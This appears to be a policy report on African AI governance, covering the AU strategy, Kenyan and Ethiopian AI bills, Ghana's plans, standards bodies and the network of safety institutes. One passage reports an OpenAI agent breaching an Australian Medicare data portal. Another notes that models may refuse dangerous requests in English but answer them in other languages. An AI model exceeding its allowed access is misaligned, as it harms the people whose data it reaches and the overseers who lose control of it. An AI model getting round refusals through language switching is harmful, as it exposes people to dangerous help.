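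Turobov writes that the AU consistently rejects imported ethics and the copying of foreign regulation, while Yilma and Wodajo argue that its strategy borrows much of its content from abroad. Both can be right, because Turobov looks at what the AU says about itself, and Yilma and Wodajo look at where its ideas came from. The comparison with the May draft favours Yilma and Wodajo, at least on regulation, because the AU added the foreign examples at the last stage.

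### Agreeing before the talks close

Spiniello accepts Bradford's account of how rules spread, but objects that it doesn't show where new priorities come from. The AU can put its priorities into shared texts and coordinate its members' positions before the final stages of a negotiation. Spiniello's reply doesn't require the AI strategy to be wholly original. She reads the strategy together with the Malabo Convention, the Data Policy Framework and an African declaration on freedom of expression, and does not claim that the AU has become a fourth digital empire.

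Negotiators spend the last weeks arguing over words already in the draft, so a government that proposes a new idea then has to persuade everyone to reopen the text. If many governments bring the same wording at the start, others have to respond to it.

At least once, African governments have agreed on a detailed position of their own in time for UN talks. On 31 January 2024 the AU's Peace and Security Council adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, and the AU submitted it to a UN working group whose mandate ran until 2025. The position has eleven sections on particular legal concepts such as sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG*. A January 2025 article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, found that the AU went further than the EU on human rights. The EU had mainly declared that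 these rights apply online, while the AU also raised problems that African states face in particular. This evidence does not show that the UN group adopted the AU's position.

African countries were late with AI. When the AU adopted its strategy, UN members had been working from a draft of the Global Digital Compact for more than three months, and the final vote was two months away. Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the compact reflects the African "cultures, beliefs and values" that Faki Mahamat had stressed in Accra.

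The South Centre (2025), a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, suggests that negotiators cite the AU's strategy as an existing regional standard in later talks at the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and the ITU. It points to the strategy's fairness principles, which it describes as based on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that stresses people's ties to their community. But Ubuntu is not one of the strategy's eight guiding principles. The AU mentions it only as an example of an African value, so negotiators would find little about it to quote.

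Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that governments can "forum shop", taking an issue to whichever body suits them. African and international frameworks set different priorities, and UNESCO, the OECD and the ITU all run AI initiatives with overlapping mandates. Research ICT Africa argues that African states will go on negotiating individually unless a binding arrangement makes the AU strategy their common starting point. If they do, a company that wants to build a data centre could play one government off against another.

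The earlier cases suggest that a text can influence countries without being binding, as FATF's Recommendations do because of the grey list. African states also did not need a binding agreement among themselves to win the 700 MHz band, because they had votes at the ITU.

The AU strategy has no penalties and no forum where its members can outvote the companies that build AI. It is also vague. When 30 African countries agreed on an interference limit for phones in 2014, they gave the ITU a single figure that other governments could test and had to accept or dispute. None of the AU's positions on AI is that specific. The closest is its call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments buy and control themselves.

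## National AI strategies and laws: borrowed or home-made

The African Union left its members to turn the Continental AI Strategy into plans of their own. By April 2026, 17 of the 55 member states had adopted a national AI strategy or policy, according to OECD's *AI governance in Africa*:

| Year | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Mauritius |
| 2020 | Egypt |
| 2022 | Rwanda, Tunisia |
| 2023 | Benin, Ghana, Senegal, Zimbabwe |
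| 2024 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia |
| 2025 | Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria |

The count is rough. The OECD also lists Lesotho among the countries still drafting, and Yilma and Wodajo give earlier dates for Egypt (2019) and Algeria (2021). Ghana is the most confusing case. The OECD policy database has a Ghanaian strategy for 2023 to 2033, but iAfrica reported that President John Mahama launched the country's first strategy, covering 2025 to 2035, on 24 April 2026. Both have eight pillars on much the same subjects, so the later one is a revision.

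### Plans, bills and laws

A strategy is a long-term plan and does not by itself create legal duties or rights. Yilma and Wodajo point out that the European Union also began with an AI strategy, in 2018. Its AI Act followed six years later. Most African countries still have only a strategy or do not have one yet.

| Kind of text | Effect | African countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy or policy | Sets the government's aims | About 17 |
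| Bill or draft law | None until it becomes law | Kenya, Ethiopia, Angola and possibly four others |
| General AI law in force | Binds companies and public bodies | Apparently none |
| Data protection law | Binds those who handle personal data, with or without AI | About 45 |

The four doubtful cases are Egypt, Ghana, Morocco and Nigeria. Tech Hive Advisory's *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports a specific legislative proposal in each, though Ghana's covers new technologies in general. The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that Egypt, Morocco and Nigeria are only considering legislation.

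People in these countries already have some legal protection against AI. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethiopia's emerging AI in criminal justice* (2026). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a similar right.

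### How data protection law spread first

In 1995 the EU restricted sending personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. A call centre in Casablanca with French customers therefore had a reason to want a Moroccan data protection law. Cape Verde passed Africa's first such law in 2001, and Tunisia, Senegal and Morocco had followed by 2009. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, Kenya, Egypt, Rwanda and Nigeria passed laws too. According to a report by the Lawyers Hub and AFD, described in iAfrica (2026), around 45 African countries now have a data protection law, and 39 have a working data protection authority, compared with fewer than ten in 2015.

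The laws did not bring as much access to Europe as governments might have hoped. The European Commission can declare a country's data protection "adequate", which lets companies send data there without special contracts. By the end of 2025 it had not done so for any African country. The Lawyers Hub and AFD want African governments to have a role in that process.

The borrowed laws have still been useful. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gave its regulator grounds for acting against Worldcoin, the company that scanned Kenyans' eyes. Yilma and Wodajo summarise a study by Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska, who found that Worldcoin had breached the Act several times and that Kenya had trouble enforcing it, particularly on deleting the data.

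### The Brussels effect for AI, step by step

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Providers of chatbots and some other systems need only tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the Act leaves most other uses alone.

Suppose that a company in Nairobi calculates credit scores, and that a lender in Frankfurt wants to use them for Kenyans who have moved to Germany. The EU's rules could reach Kenya in five steps:

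1. The AI Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU. The Nairobi company therefore has to consider the rules for high-risk uses.
2. The German lender needs evidence about the company's data, testing and human oversight, so it writes these demands into the contract.
3. Having prepared the evidence once, the company may find it cheaper to run one process for all its customers, including Kenyan ones.
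4. A company that already meets the EU's rules has little reason to oppose a similar Kenyan law, and may welcome one that puts the same costs on its rivals.
5. Kenyan legislators use the EU text as a template.

Bradford calls the change in companies' behaviour the de facto Brussels effect and the copying of laws the de jure effect. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, concentrate on the first two steps. They warn that a contract can impose EU-style demands on African suppliers that the Act does not clearly cover. A company can also take on a provider's full duties by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system.

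The third step is the weakest for AI. Meta found it simpler to offer one set of privacy controls worldwide, but a scoring company can run one model for Germany and another for Kenya. Much African use of AI also has no connection with Europe. A bank using AI to detect fraud among its Kenyan customers, for example, falls outside the Act, which does not treat fraud detection as high-risk anyway.

The Lawyers Hub and AFD put the initial cost of compliance for a high-risk system at €193,000 to €330,000. The higher figure would equal about a third of €1 million in European sales but only 0.3% of €100 million, so a small African company may decide to give up its European customers rather than comply.

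Kenya seems to have reached the fifth step without needing the third and fourth. The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* reports that the country's AI bill aims to fill gaps in existing laws and align Kenya with international standards, including the EU's AI Act. The article doesn't mention pressure from exporters.

The pattern also appears outside Africa. Thailand published a draft AI law in July 2026 with a risk-based model similar to the EU's, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026).

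Most of the EU's AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the timetable that Okoro and Radeljić follow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. A country that copies the 2024 text could therefore adopt duties that the EU itself is finding hard to apply.

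### Kenya's bill beside the EU's Act

Karen Nyamu, a senator from Kenya's ruling party, published the Artificial Intelligence Bill on 19 February 2026. It had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo, recorded it at the second-reading stage and found no recorded vote on it. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's commentary, reproduces the clauses, so readers can compare them with the EU's.

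| Subject | EU AI Act | Kenya's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What AI produces from its inputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The same four |
| Banned uses | Named in the Act | Systems that pose "severe threats", for regulations to define |
| High-risk uses | Particular uses, such as credit scoring | Whole sectors, including health, finance, education and farming |
| Study of effects on human rights | Required of some users, such as public bodies | Required for every high-risk system |
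| Jobs | Employers must tell workers about high-risk systems | Providers must assess job losses and offset them, for instance by retraining |
| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both |

The EU's AI Act has close counterparts to the four risk tiers, the duties on record-keeping and cybersecurity, the public register of high-risk systems and the supervised trials known as sandboxes. The EU itself took most of its definition of AI from the OECD.

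Kenya's drafters also copied from Kenyan sources. A clause about the AI Commissioner's budget lets the "Data Commissioner", who heads a different office, set up reserve funds. Two cross-references are also off by one clause. The clause on offences cites section 32 for the assessment of job losses, which is in clause 33, and applies its penalties to offences under section 34, although the offences are in clause 35. Parliament can easily correct these errors, but if it doesn't, they could help a defendant contest a charge.

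The difference in high-risk uses could matter most in practice. Suppose a small company sends maize farmers advice about pests by text message. Farming advice is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Under the Kenyan bill, a system "used in" agriculture belongs in the high-risk tier, so unless the regulations narrow this, the company would have to:

- assess the system's risks and its effects on human rights before launch;
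- keep records of its inputs, training data and outputs for at least five years;
- report to the Commissioner every year.

Participants at the OECD's Nairobi workshop in March 2026 identified farming as an area where AI could help Africa, but heard that small farmers will seldom pay for AI advice. A company selling that advice would have little income to cover the paperwork required by Kenya's bill. The bill includes farming because it is important to Kenya, but adding a local concern to a European list does not make the rule suitable there.

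Other local clauses have clearer reasons. The bill would make it a crime to produce harmful fake images or recordings of people without their consent, which iAfrica links to concern about deepfakes before future elections. Two weeks before the bill appeared, Kenya's High Court issued an order in a case about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI. The bill also covers the county governments, which run Kenya's public clinics and farm advice services, and gives them seats on an advisory committee.

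TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) reports that the Commissioner's wide powers would include inspecting AI systems and gaining access to training data. But the highest fine would be negligible for a large foreign company, and the prison terms would mainly threaten people whom the Kenyan police can reach. The fine is also about a sixth of the Lawyers Hub's lowest estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's rules. If complying with Kenya's rules cost anywhere near that much, a company could save money by risking the fine, though its directors would still have to consider prison.

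### Ethiopia's draft

Ethiopia's draft Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Proclamation, dated August 2025, also follows the EU's approach. Yilma and Wodajo report that articles 5 to 8 set out risk levels and prohibited systems, that article 11 gives the state's Ethiopian AI Institute its regulatory powers, and that article 14 lists criminal penalties.

Ethiopia has borrowed the EU's risk levels, but the Institute is the local part of the plan. Under a 2022 regulation, it does research, develops and sells AI products, drafts policy and laws, helps the police with crimes that involve AI, and regulates private research and development. It would thus supervise its own competitors. The EU, by contrast, requires the national authorities that enforce its AI Act to act independently and impartially.

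The Institute's legal team wrote the draft law. Yilma, one of the best-known critics of copying Europe, gave the team detailed comments during a visit to Addis Ababa, and they promised to incorporate them, according to the University of Leeds' *Dr Kinfe Yilma visits Addis Ababa to address the governance of AI*.

### What governments plan to build

National AI strategies deal more with what a country should build than with what it should forbid, and borrowing from the EU is harder to find in them. Nigeria concluded that training its own frontier-scale models would cost too much. According to the OECD, it prefers to collect good data and build specialised models for farming, health, law and public administration. Egypt has developed an Arabic model, Karnak, which it treats as national infrastructure and which officials already use to process government documents. Egypt also has a national governance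 framework and guidelines on trustworthy AI, but these are separate from its plans for Karnak.

Ghana's strategy has the boldest ideas. The *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, 2025) proposes GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data. All government agencies would have to use it, so that civil servants stop typing confidential information into foreign chatbots. The ministry also wants a trillion tokens (word fragments) of Ghanaian data by 2030, and a private Ghanaian laboratory that competes worldwide to build artificial general intelligence.

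Ghana's ministry is aiming for 10²¹ operations per second of computing power by 2027 and 10²⁵ by 2035. An advanced data-centre AI chip manages about 10¹⁵, so the 2027 target would take about a million chips, five times as many as xAI had in Memphis in 2025. In April 2026 the cabinet approved $250 million for a national AI computing centre. At $30,000 a chip, the whole sum would buy about 8,300 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The target is home-made in the sense that no donor or foreign law required it, but it suits Ghana's conditions less well than anything the country borrowed from abroad.

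Ghana modelled its planned regulator, the Responsible AI Authority, on Singapore's National AI Office, Egypt's National AI Council and Britain's Office for AI. The British government had folded its office into a ministry in 2024, before Ghana finished the text of its plan. The Egyptian model is more interesting because it shows one African government borrowing from another, although Ghana borrowed a way to organise officials rather than a rule that companies must follow.

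Ghana's new authority would start inside the Data Protection Commission, according to MyJoyOnline. Its place in government is still unclear. Business Day Ghana (2026) reported criticism that the strategy names a Responsible AI Authority, a Responsible AI Office and a National AI Office without defining how they would work together. The ministry's list of recommendations includes both the authority and a National AI Office.

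### Who pays for the drafting

Germany's FAIR Forward programme and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supported the drafting of Ghana's strategy, as did Ghana's Data Protection Commission, a university laboratory in Kumasi and a local AI company. iAfrica also lists two UN bodies, UNDP and UNESCO, as supporters. Ghana describes the strategy as fully aligned with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and UNESCO, with support from the European Commission, is now assessing the country's readiness for AI. FAIR Forward also supported Rwanda's AI policy.

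Donors can shape a strategy without writing it, because they choose the consultants, workshops and examples that officials see. For example, AFD and Britain helped pay for the OECD's workshop in Nairobi, whose conclusions will go into a policy toolkit that the OECD is designing around its own AI principles. This also gives African officials a small chance to influence the toolkit, because the OECD is using their experience to write it.

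Effoduh (2026) argues in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* that African frameworks translate outside models with little adaptation to local legal traditions. He calls this "normative mimicry" and argues that it reproduces hierarchies from colonial rule.

Whether a text follows Europe seems to depend more on the type of document than on foreign funding. Ghana's strategy had German and British support, but its main recommendations include no risk tiers or banned uses, and it proposes an artificial general intelligence laboratory, which a European aid agency seems unlikely to have asked for. The Kenyan bill is much closer to the EU's Act, yet the Parliament of Kenya's summary names a senator as its source and mentions no outside funder. Ministries write strategies around their own ambitions, whereas people drafting a law look for an existing one to work from,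 and the EU's is the most complete law on AI.

In *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (November 2026), Okolo, Abiero and Musoni look beyond donors to the influence of the EU's laws, the rivalry between the United States and China, and international AI safety summits. They also find that African governments have paid too little attention to how much AI rules depend on data rules. Kenya's bill does better than most on this point, because it requires companies with high-risk systems to comply with the Data Protection Act.

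### The case against copying Europe

Yilma and Mutung'u want African countries to have AI laws, but their first objection is to passing new laws while governments leave older ones unenforced. Many African countries have data protection laws but no authority to apply them, or an authority without enough money. The Lawyers Hub's figures suggest that only about six of the 45 still have no working authority, so lack of resources is now probably the bigger problem. Strategies can also go unimplemented. According to the Lawyers Hub and AFD, none of the bodies Zimbabwe plans to create under its strategy is operating yet.

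Their second objection is that the EU wrote its rules for rich markets with well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They accept that the EU's approach is not bad in itself. But a government that begins with the European text may never ask what AI is doing in its own country. They want legislators to start by finding out:

- how companies and public services already use AI;
- who controls the data;
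- who suffers when a system makes a mistake;
- whose interests nobody protects.

One of their examples is automated content moderation. Social media companies use AI to remove hate speech, but it works poorly in African languages. Yilma and Wodajo summarise research by Felicity Mulford, Nuhu Ibrahim and Riza Batista-Navarro, who found that language models have trouble with hate speech in Ethiopia, where political and ethnic tension makes it especially dangerous. The EU's AI Act does not list content moderation as a high-risk use, and the EU regulates social media companies under another law, so an African country that copied only the AI Act would miss the problem.

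Some Kenyans who work on technology policy thought the country's AI bill was premature and too influenced by the EU, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. By contrast, Kenya had waited years before writing detailed rules for mobile money.

### The case for borrowing

Drafting an AI law from scratch is slow and needs specialists. The EU took six years to get from a strategy to a law, even with a large permanent staff and an expert group. One Kenyan senator, in a country with few AI lawyers, could publish a complete bill of 37 clauses by starting from the EU's categories.

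A similar law can also help exporters. If Kenya asks for roughly the same records as the EU, the credit-scoring company in Nairobi can prepare them once. A foreign supplier is also more likely to have the right documents ready for a Kenyan bank. But the benefit has limits. Dozens of countries passed European-style data protection laws without getting an EU adequacy decision, and companies must still meet the AI Act's requirements even if their own country has a similar law.

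Another advantage of borrowing a law, in principle, is that its wording has already been tested. Courts and regulators have been interpreting European data protection law since the 1990s, so a judge in Nairobi can look up what a disputed phrase has meant elsewhere. The AI Act is too new to offer much of this guidance. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and there are very few decisions about high-risk systems. Okoro and Radeljić list basic terms that still need interpretation, including what it means to "use" an AI system's output in the EU.

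The OECD takes a middle position. Officials and experts at the Nairobi workshop saw the risk-based approach as practical, but the OECD found that most countries could make better progress by strengthening existing laws and regulators than by passing a general AI law. For example, a medicines regulator could set conditions for diagnostic software, just as a central bank can for AI in lending.

This approach is less effective for AI systems that foreign companies run from abroad. The OECD found few tools for dealing with these beyond taxing companies' local revenue and setting broad conditions for market access. The Kenyan and Ethiopian bills would not solve the problem either, because they copy the EU's rules but neither country has a market the size of the EU's.

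### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, after releasing a policy framework in 2024. In the gazette, the communications department called the draft a work in progress and "a point of departure", according to UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The government withdrew the draft before the end of the month because readers had found AI-generated academic and legal references in it.

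Chatbots can produce plausible references to sources that don't exist, but checking each one takes a few minutes in a library catalogue or legal database. South Africa has some of the continent's strongest universities and law firms, so it had people who could have checked, and the failure was procedural. The Lawyers Hub and AFD concluded that governments should verify their own policies to the same standard they demand of the AI systems they regulate.

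The discovery casts doubt on the policy proposals, because a reader could no longer tell which had real research behind them, but it does not show that a chatbot wrote them. Language models learn mostly from text written in rich countries, so an official who relies on one to draft a policy may import foreign assumptions without knowing where they came from. The EU's influence on Kenya's bill, by contrast, is visible to anyone who compares the two texts.

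### Evidence on capacity

At an OECD workshop in Nairobi on 10 and 11 March 2026, senior officials from 12 African countries reported that data protection authorities, telecoms regulators and other bodies already had relevant powers, but few staff able to assess risks specific to AI. They said responsibility was spread across ministries that had only begun to coordinate. Pilot projects tended to run out of money for maintenance, skilled people left for jobs abroad, and aid budgets were shrinking. The officials knew these problems at first hand, but they had a reason to stress a lack of resources in front of donors, and the OECD did not measure the shortages.

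A survey from December 2025 gives some numbers on skills. Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, collected 156 responses online, mainly through university networks:

| Country | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Ghana | 57.8% |
| Rwanda | 17.5% |
| Namibia | 15.6% |
| Kenya | 5.2% |
| Zambia | 3.9% |

The survey included about eight people from Kenya and about six from Zambia, so it is weak evidence about either country. Nearly two-thirds of respondents were men, and the largest group was aged 18 to 24. The researchers did not choose respondents at random and did not ask about regulators.

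Respondents generally agreed that AI would shape their field within ten years. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), however, students averaged 1.43 for taking AI-related courses or research and 0.98 for taking part in AI activities, both of which mean "occasionally". Aryee and colleagues write in their summary that most people who found their AI courses very relevant felt well prepared for work, but in their own breakdown 28% agreed, 22% disagreed and 41% were neutral.

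Regulators will have to recruit from this pool of graduates and compete with banks, phone companies and foreign employers for the best of them. Kenya's bill would require the Commissioner to have a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management. It leaves the qualifications of the inspectors, who would do most of the technical work, to later regulations. The office would depend on money from the National Assembly and could also accept grants and donations. The Lawyers Hub and AFD think the bill's credibility depends on proper funding from the start.

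## Who writes AI safety standards

A law can require a company to assess the risks of its AI system without explaining how. Somebody has to decide what to test, how many failures are too many and who checks the result. Regulators in Nairobi or Abuja will probably turn to methods that people have already worked out elsewhere, in five main places:

| Where | Who takes part | What it takes | African presence |
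|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each developer, for its own models | A frontier model and staff to test it | None |
| Government testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU, in one network | Specialist testers, and access granted by developers | Kenya |
| ISO/IEC committee SC 42 | National standards bodies, about 40 with a vote | Experts' time and travel | Five voting members |
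| European standards bodies | Standards bodies of 34 European countries | Experts' time and knowledge of EU law | None |
| EU code of practice | Thirteen appointed experts and about 1,000 other participants | Knowledge of frontier models | None among the thirteen |

### Companies' own frameworks

Frontier developers write the most detailed rules for their own models. In a safety framework, a company typically lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them. It also commits to steps such as adding safeguards or delaying the release if a model crosses a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. Chinese companies signed a separate commitment through an industry alliance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

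None of the 16 companies was African. Two came from the United Arab Emirates, which had spent heavily on developing its own models. A regulator in Accra can read a company's framework but has no say over its thresholds and cannot easily check whether the company keeps its promises. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, notes that outsiders in general cannot judge this from companies' statements alone.

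### Government institutes and their network

Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems. Its testers need the developers' cooperation, which they have received partly because the companies want good relations with the British government.

In November 2024 the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a rich economy. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

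The network now works mainly on how to test models. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices for automated tests (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). Members met again in Seoul that summer, when they completed their first guide for independent testers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice:

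- define what the test is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
- run and score tests in ways that allow comparison;
- try hard enough to bring out what a model can do;
- keep logs and look for mistakes in the test itself.

Members also published papers on open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole product instead of the model alone, and Canada's wrote about how much testers should disclose. France's paper on testing with limited resources may be the most useful to an African regulator. It recommends working out which decision a test will inform, and starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

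Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya at the San Francisco launch (Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). The members agreed there on six principles for assessing risk, including transparency and reproducibility (KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*). Kenya joined without a safety institute of its own, and it did not write any of the three papers. It took part in a joint exercise in which members compared how open-weight models behaved in ten languages, including Swahili. Such comparisons are useful because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language. But there is no sign yet that Kenya has changed the network's methods.

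Kenya's seat in the network of AI safety institutes could become more valuable if the institutes write standards themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a proposal that they do so, because their expertise would let them work faster than ISO and IEC. They might also seem less legitimate, since the network has only ten members. Every other African country would lose the vote it can have at ISO.

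### What Australia learned late

Rich countries without frontier AI developers also depend on what those companies disclose. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

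Australia had belonged to the network from the start, but the network's published work is about test methods, and membership gives no right to hear about incidents. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that only about a quarter had fairly stable domestic arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Lower-income countries were especially weak in testing, though the sample included only three.

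Requiring developers to notify affected governments promptly would help Australia as much as Kenya. African governments that wanted such a rule could seek rich allies, as they did with the UAE over the 700 MHz band.

### SC 42, where any country can join

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Any country's national standards body may join as a participating member, which can vote, or as an observer. ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, and the committee has since grown to about 40 and 25. Five of the voting members are African: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Ecuador, India, Malaysia and the Philippines also have votes.

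Under the ISO/IEC directives, decisions normally need a simple majority of the participating members who vote. Uganda's vote therefore counts as much as that of the United States, whereas in 3GPP companies write the proposals and cast the votes. But ISO/IEC members can vote only on what somebody has drafted, and working groups do most of the drafting.

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, listed 17 leadership posts in SC 42 and its groups. The chair and the committee manager were American. The only person from an African standards body was Avashlin Moodley of South Africa, who represented ISO's committee on language and terminology as joint leader of a group it shares with SC 42.

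India found another way to influence a standard, by having an Indian expert edit it. In 2020 the committee reappointed Gautam Banerjee as editor of a standard on managing big data projects. An editor keeps the draft and proposes how to resolve other members' comments, which gives the editor's country more influence than a vote at the end.

Cost still keeps members away, even though the directives call for remote participation where possible. In October 2020 SC 42 planned to hold its next seven meetings in Europe, Israel, Australia and South Korea, but the pandemic moved four of them online. At the parent committee's meeting in São Paulo in May 2026, Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries among the 25 participating members present, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

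ISO also lists 28 outside organisations that can follow the committee's work, of which at least ten are European and none is African. One of the 28, the industry consortium MLCommons, reports that two of SC 42's new standards on testing AI now refer to MLCommons benchmarks. A consortium can therefore supply the content of an international test, so a country that wants its own languages or problems covered may have to approach the consortium as well as the committee.

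The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO) could apply for the same status. In October 2025 it signed a technical cooperation agreement with ISO (Rwanda Standards Board, *ISO and ARSO sign landmark Kigali Agreement to boost technical cooperation*, 2025). One of the agreement's main aims is to speed up the adoption of international standards in Africa. That would help African exporters, but countries can adopt a standard without having influenced it.

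China came late to ISO and IEC and is now the most active participant in both. Its leadership positions in their technical committees grew between five- and 17-fold, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition*. As in 3GPP, China had large companies that could spare engineers for standards work.

Countries can also write standards at home. In April 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards put a code of practice for AI applications out for public comment (*Public Review Cover Letter DKS 3007_2024_AI Code of Practice*, 2024). Kenya was not a voting member of SC 42, so it could not vote for the same ideas there.

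### Europe's standards and code of practice

The standards that support the EU's AI Act come from a joint committee of two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. A large foreign company can take part through a European subsidiary, but few African companies have one.

An African country has an indirect route into European AI standards through SC 42. Under a long-standing agreement, ISO and CEN can develop a standard together, and in 2022 SC 42 set up a group to look for European AI projects suited to joint work. If SC 42 and its European counterpart share a draft, Rwanda's comments on it could end up in a European standard. This would not work for texts that the Europeans write alone.

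The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of large models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs, but none of the thirteen worked at an African institution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

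The Brussels effect may work better for safety standards than for credit scoring, because a frontier developer usually releases the same model worldwide. If the code leads a developer to find and fix a dangerous ability before release, people in Lagos benefit too, although their government had no part in deciding which dangers the developer should look for.

### How African governments talk about AI risks

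African governments may be absent partly because they have other priorities. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU. They thought the collection too small and varied for computer analysis, so they read each document in full and rated its tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to safety. They also rated how detailed the strategies were.

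Every strategy scored "high" on development. The scores for safety varied:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

What leaders say in public can differ from the strategy. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high, but its speeches scored low.

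Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, which existing systems already cause, from "structural" ones, which grow as AI becomes more capable. Disinformation, biased algorithms and misuse of surveillance are proximate risks. Structural risks include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. When African governments discussed safety, they almost always meant proximate risks. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that structural risks seem to get no attention in policies and strategies.

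That claim is too strong. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", both close to the concentration of power that Iluobe and Selvan call structural, and the AU's strategy mentions existential risks. The ratings also depend on two readers' judgement, and the speeches include only occasions when AI was the main subject. The broad pattern is still believable, because mentioning existential risk in a strategy falls far short of having a programme of work on it.

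One explanation is that safety is a luxury that governments can afford only after they have dealt with hospitals, schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but reply that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already happening, and that technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. Both replies are reasonable, but the harms they cite are mostly immediate, so neither is strong evidence that a poor country should spend scarce money on structural risks.

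Their warning about Africa's position is more persuasive. They note that only one African country takes part in the network of AI safety institutes, while a few governments build the institutions that will deal with advanced AI. If these arrangements become established as GSM did, latecomers will find them hard to change.

### An African agenda, and the case for local harms

Researchers from across the continent have proposed what African governments should do. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, examined national strategies and the AU's strategy and found severe gaps in technical capacity, governance and participation. Only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, though several had teams that respond to computer security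 incidents. Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

- protect the human rights of the people most exposed to harm from AI;
- set up an African AI safety institute;
- teach the public about AI;
- build an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- hold a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security.

The language tests are the most distinctive proposal, because nobody outside Africa is likely to do them as well. Cecil Abungu of the ILINA Program, a Nairobi AI safety research group, contributed to the paper and to a 2026 study, led by Gathoni Ireri, which found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings. An African institute could start with that problem without having its own frontier model.

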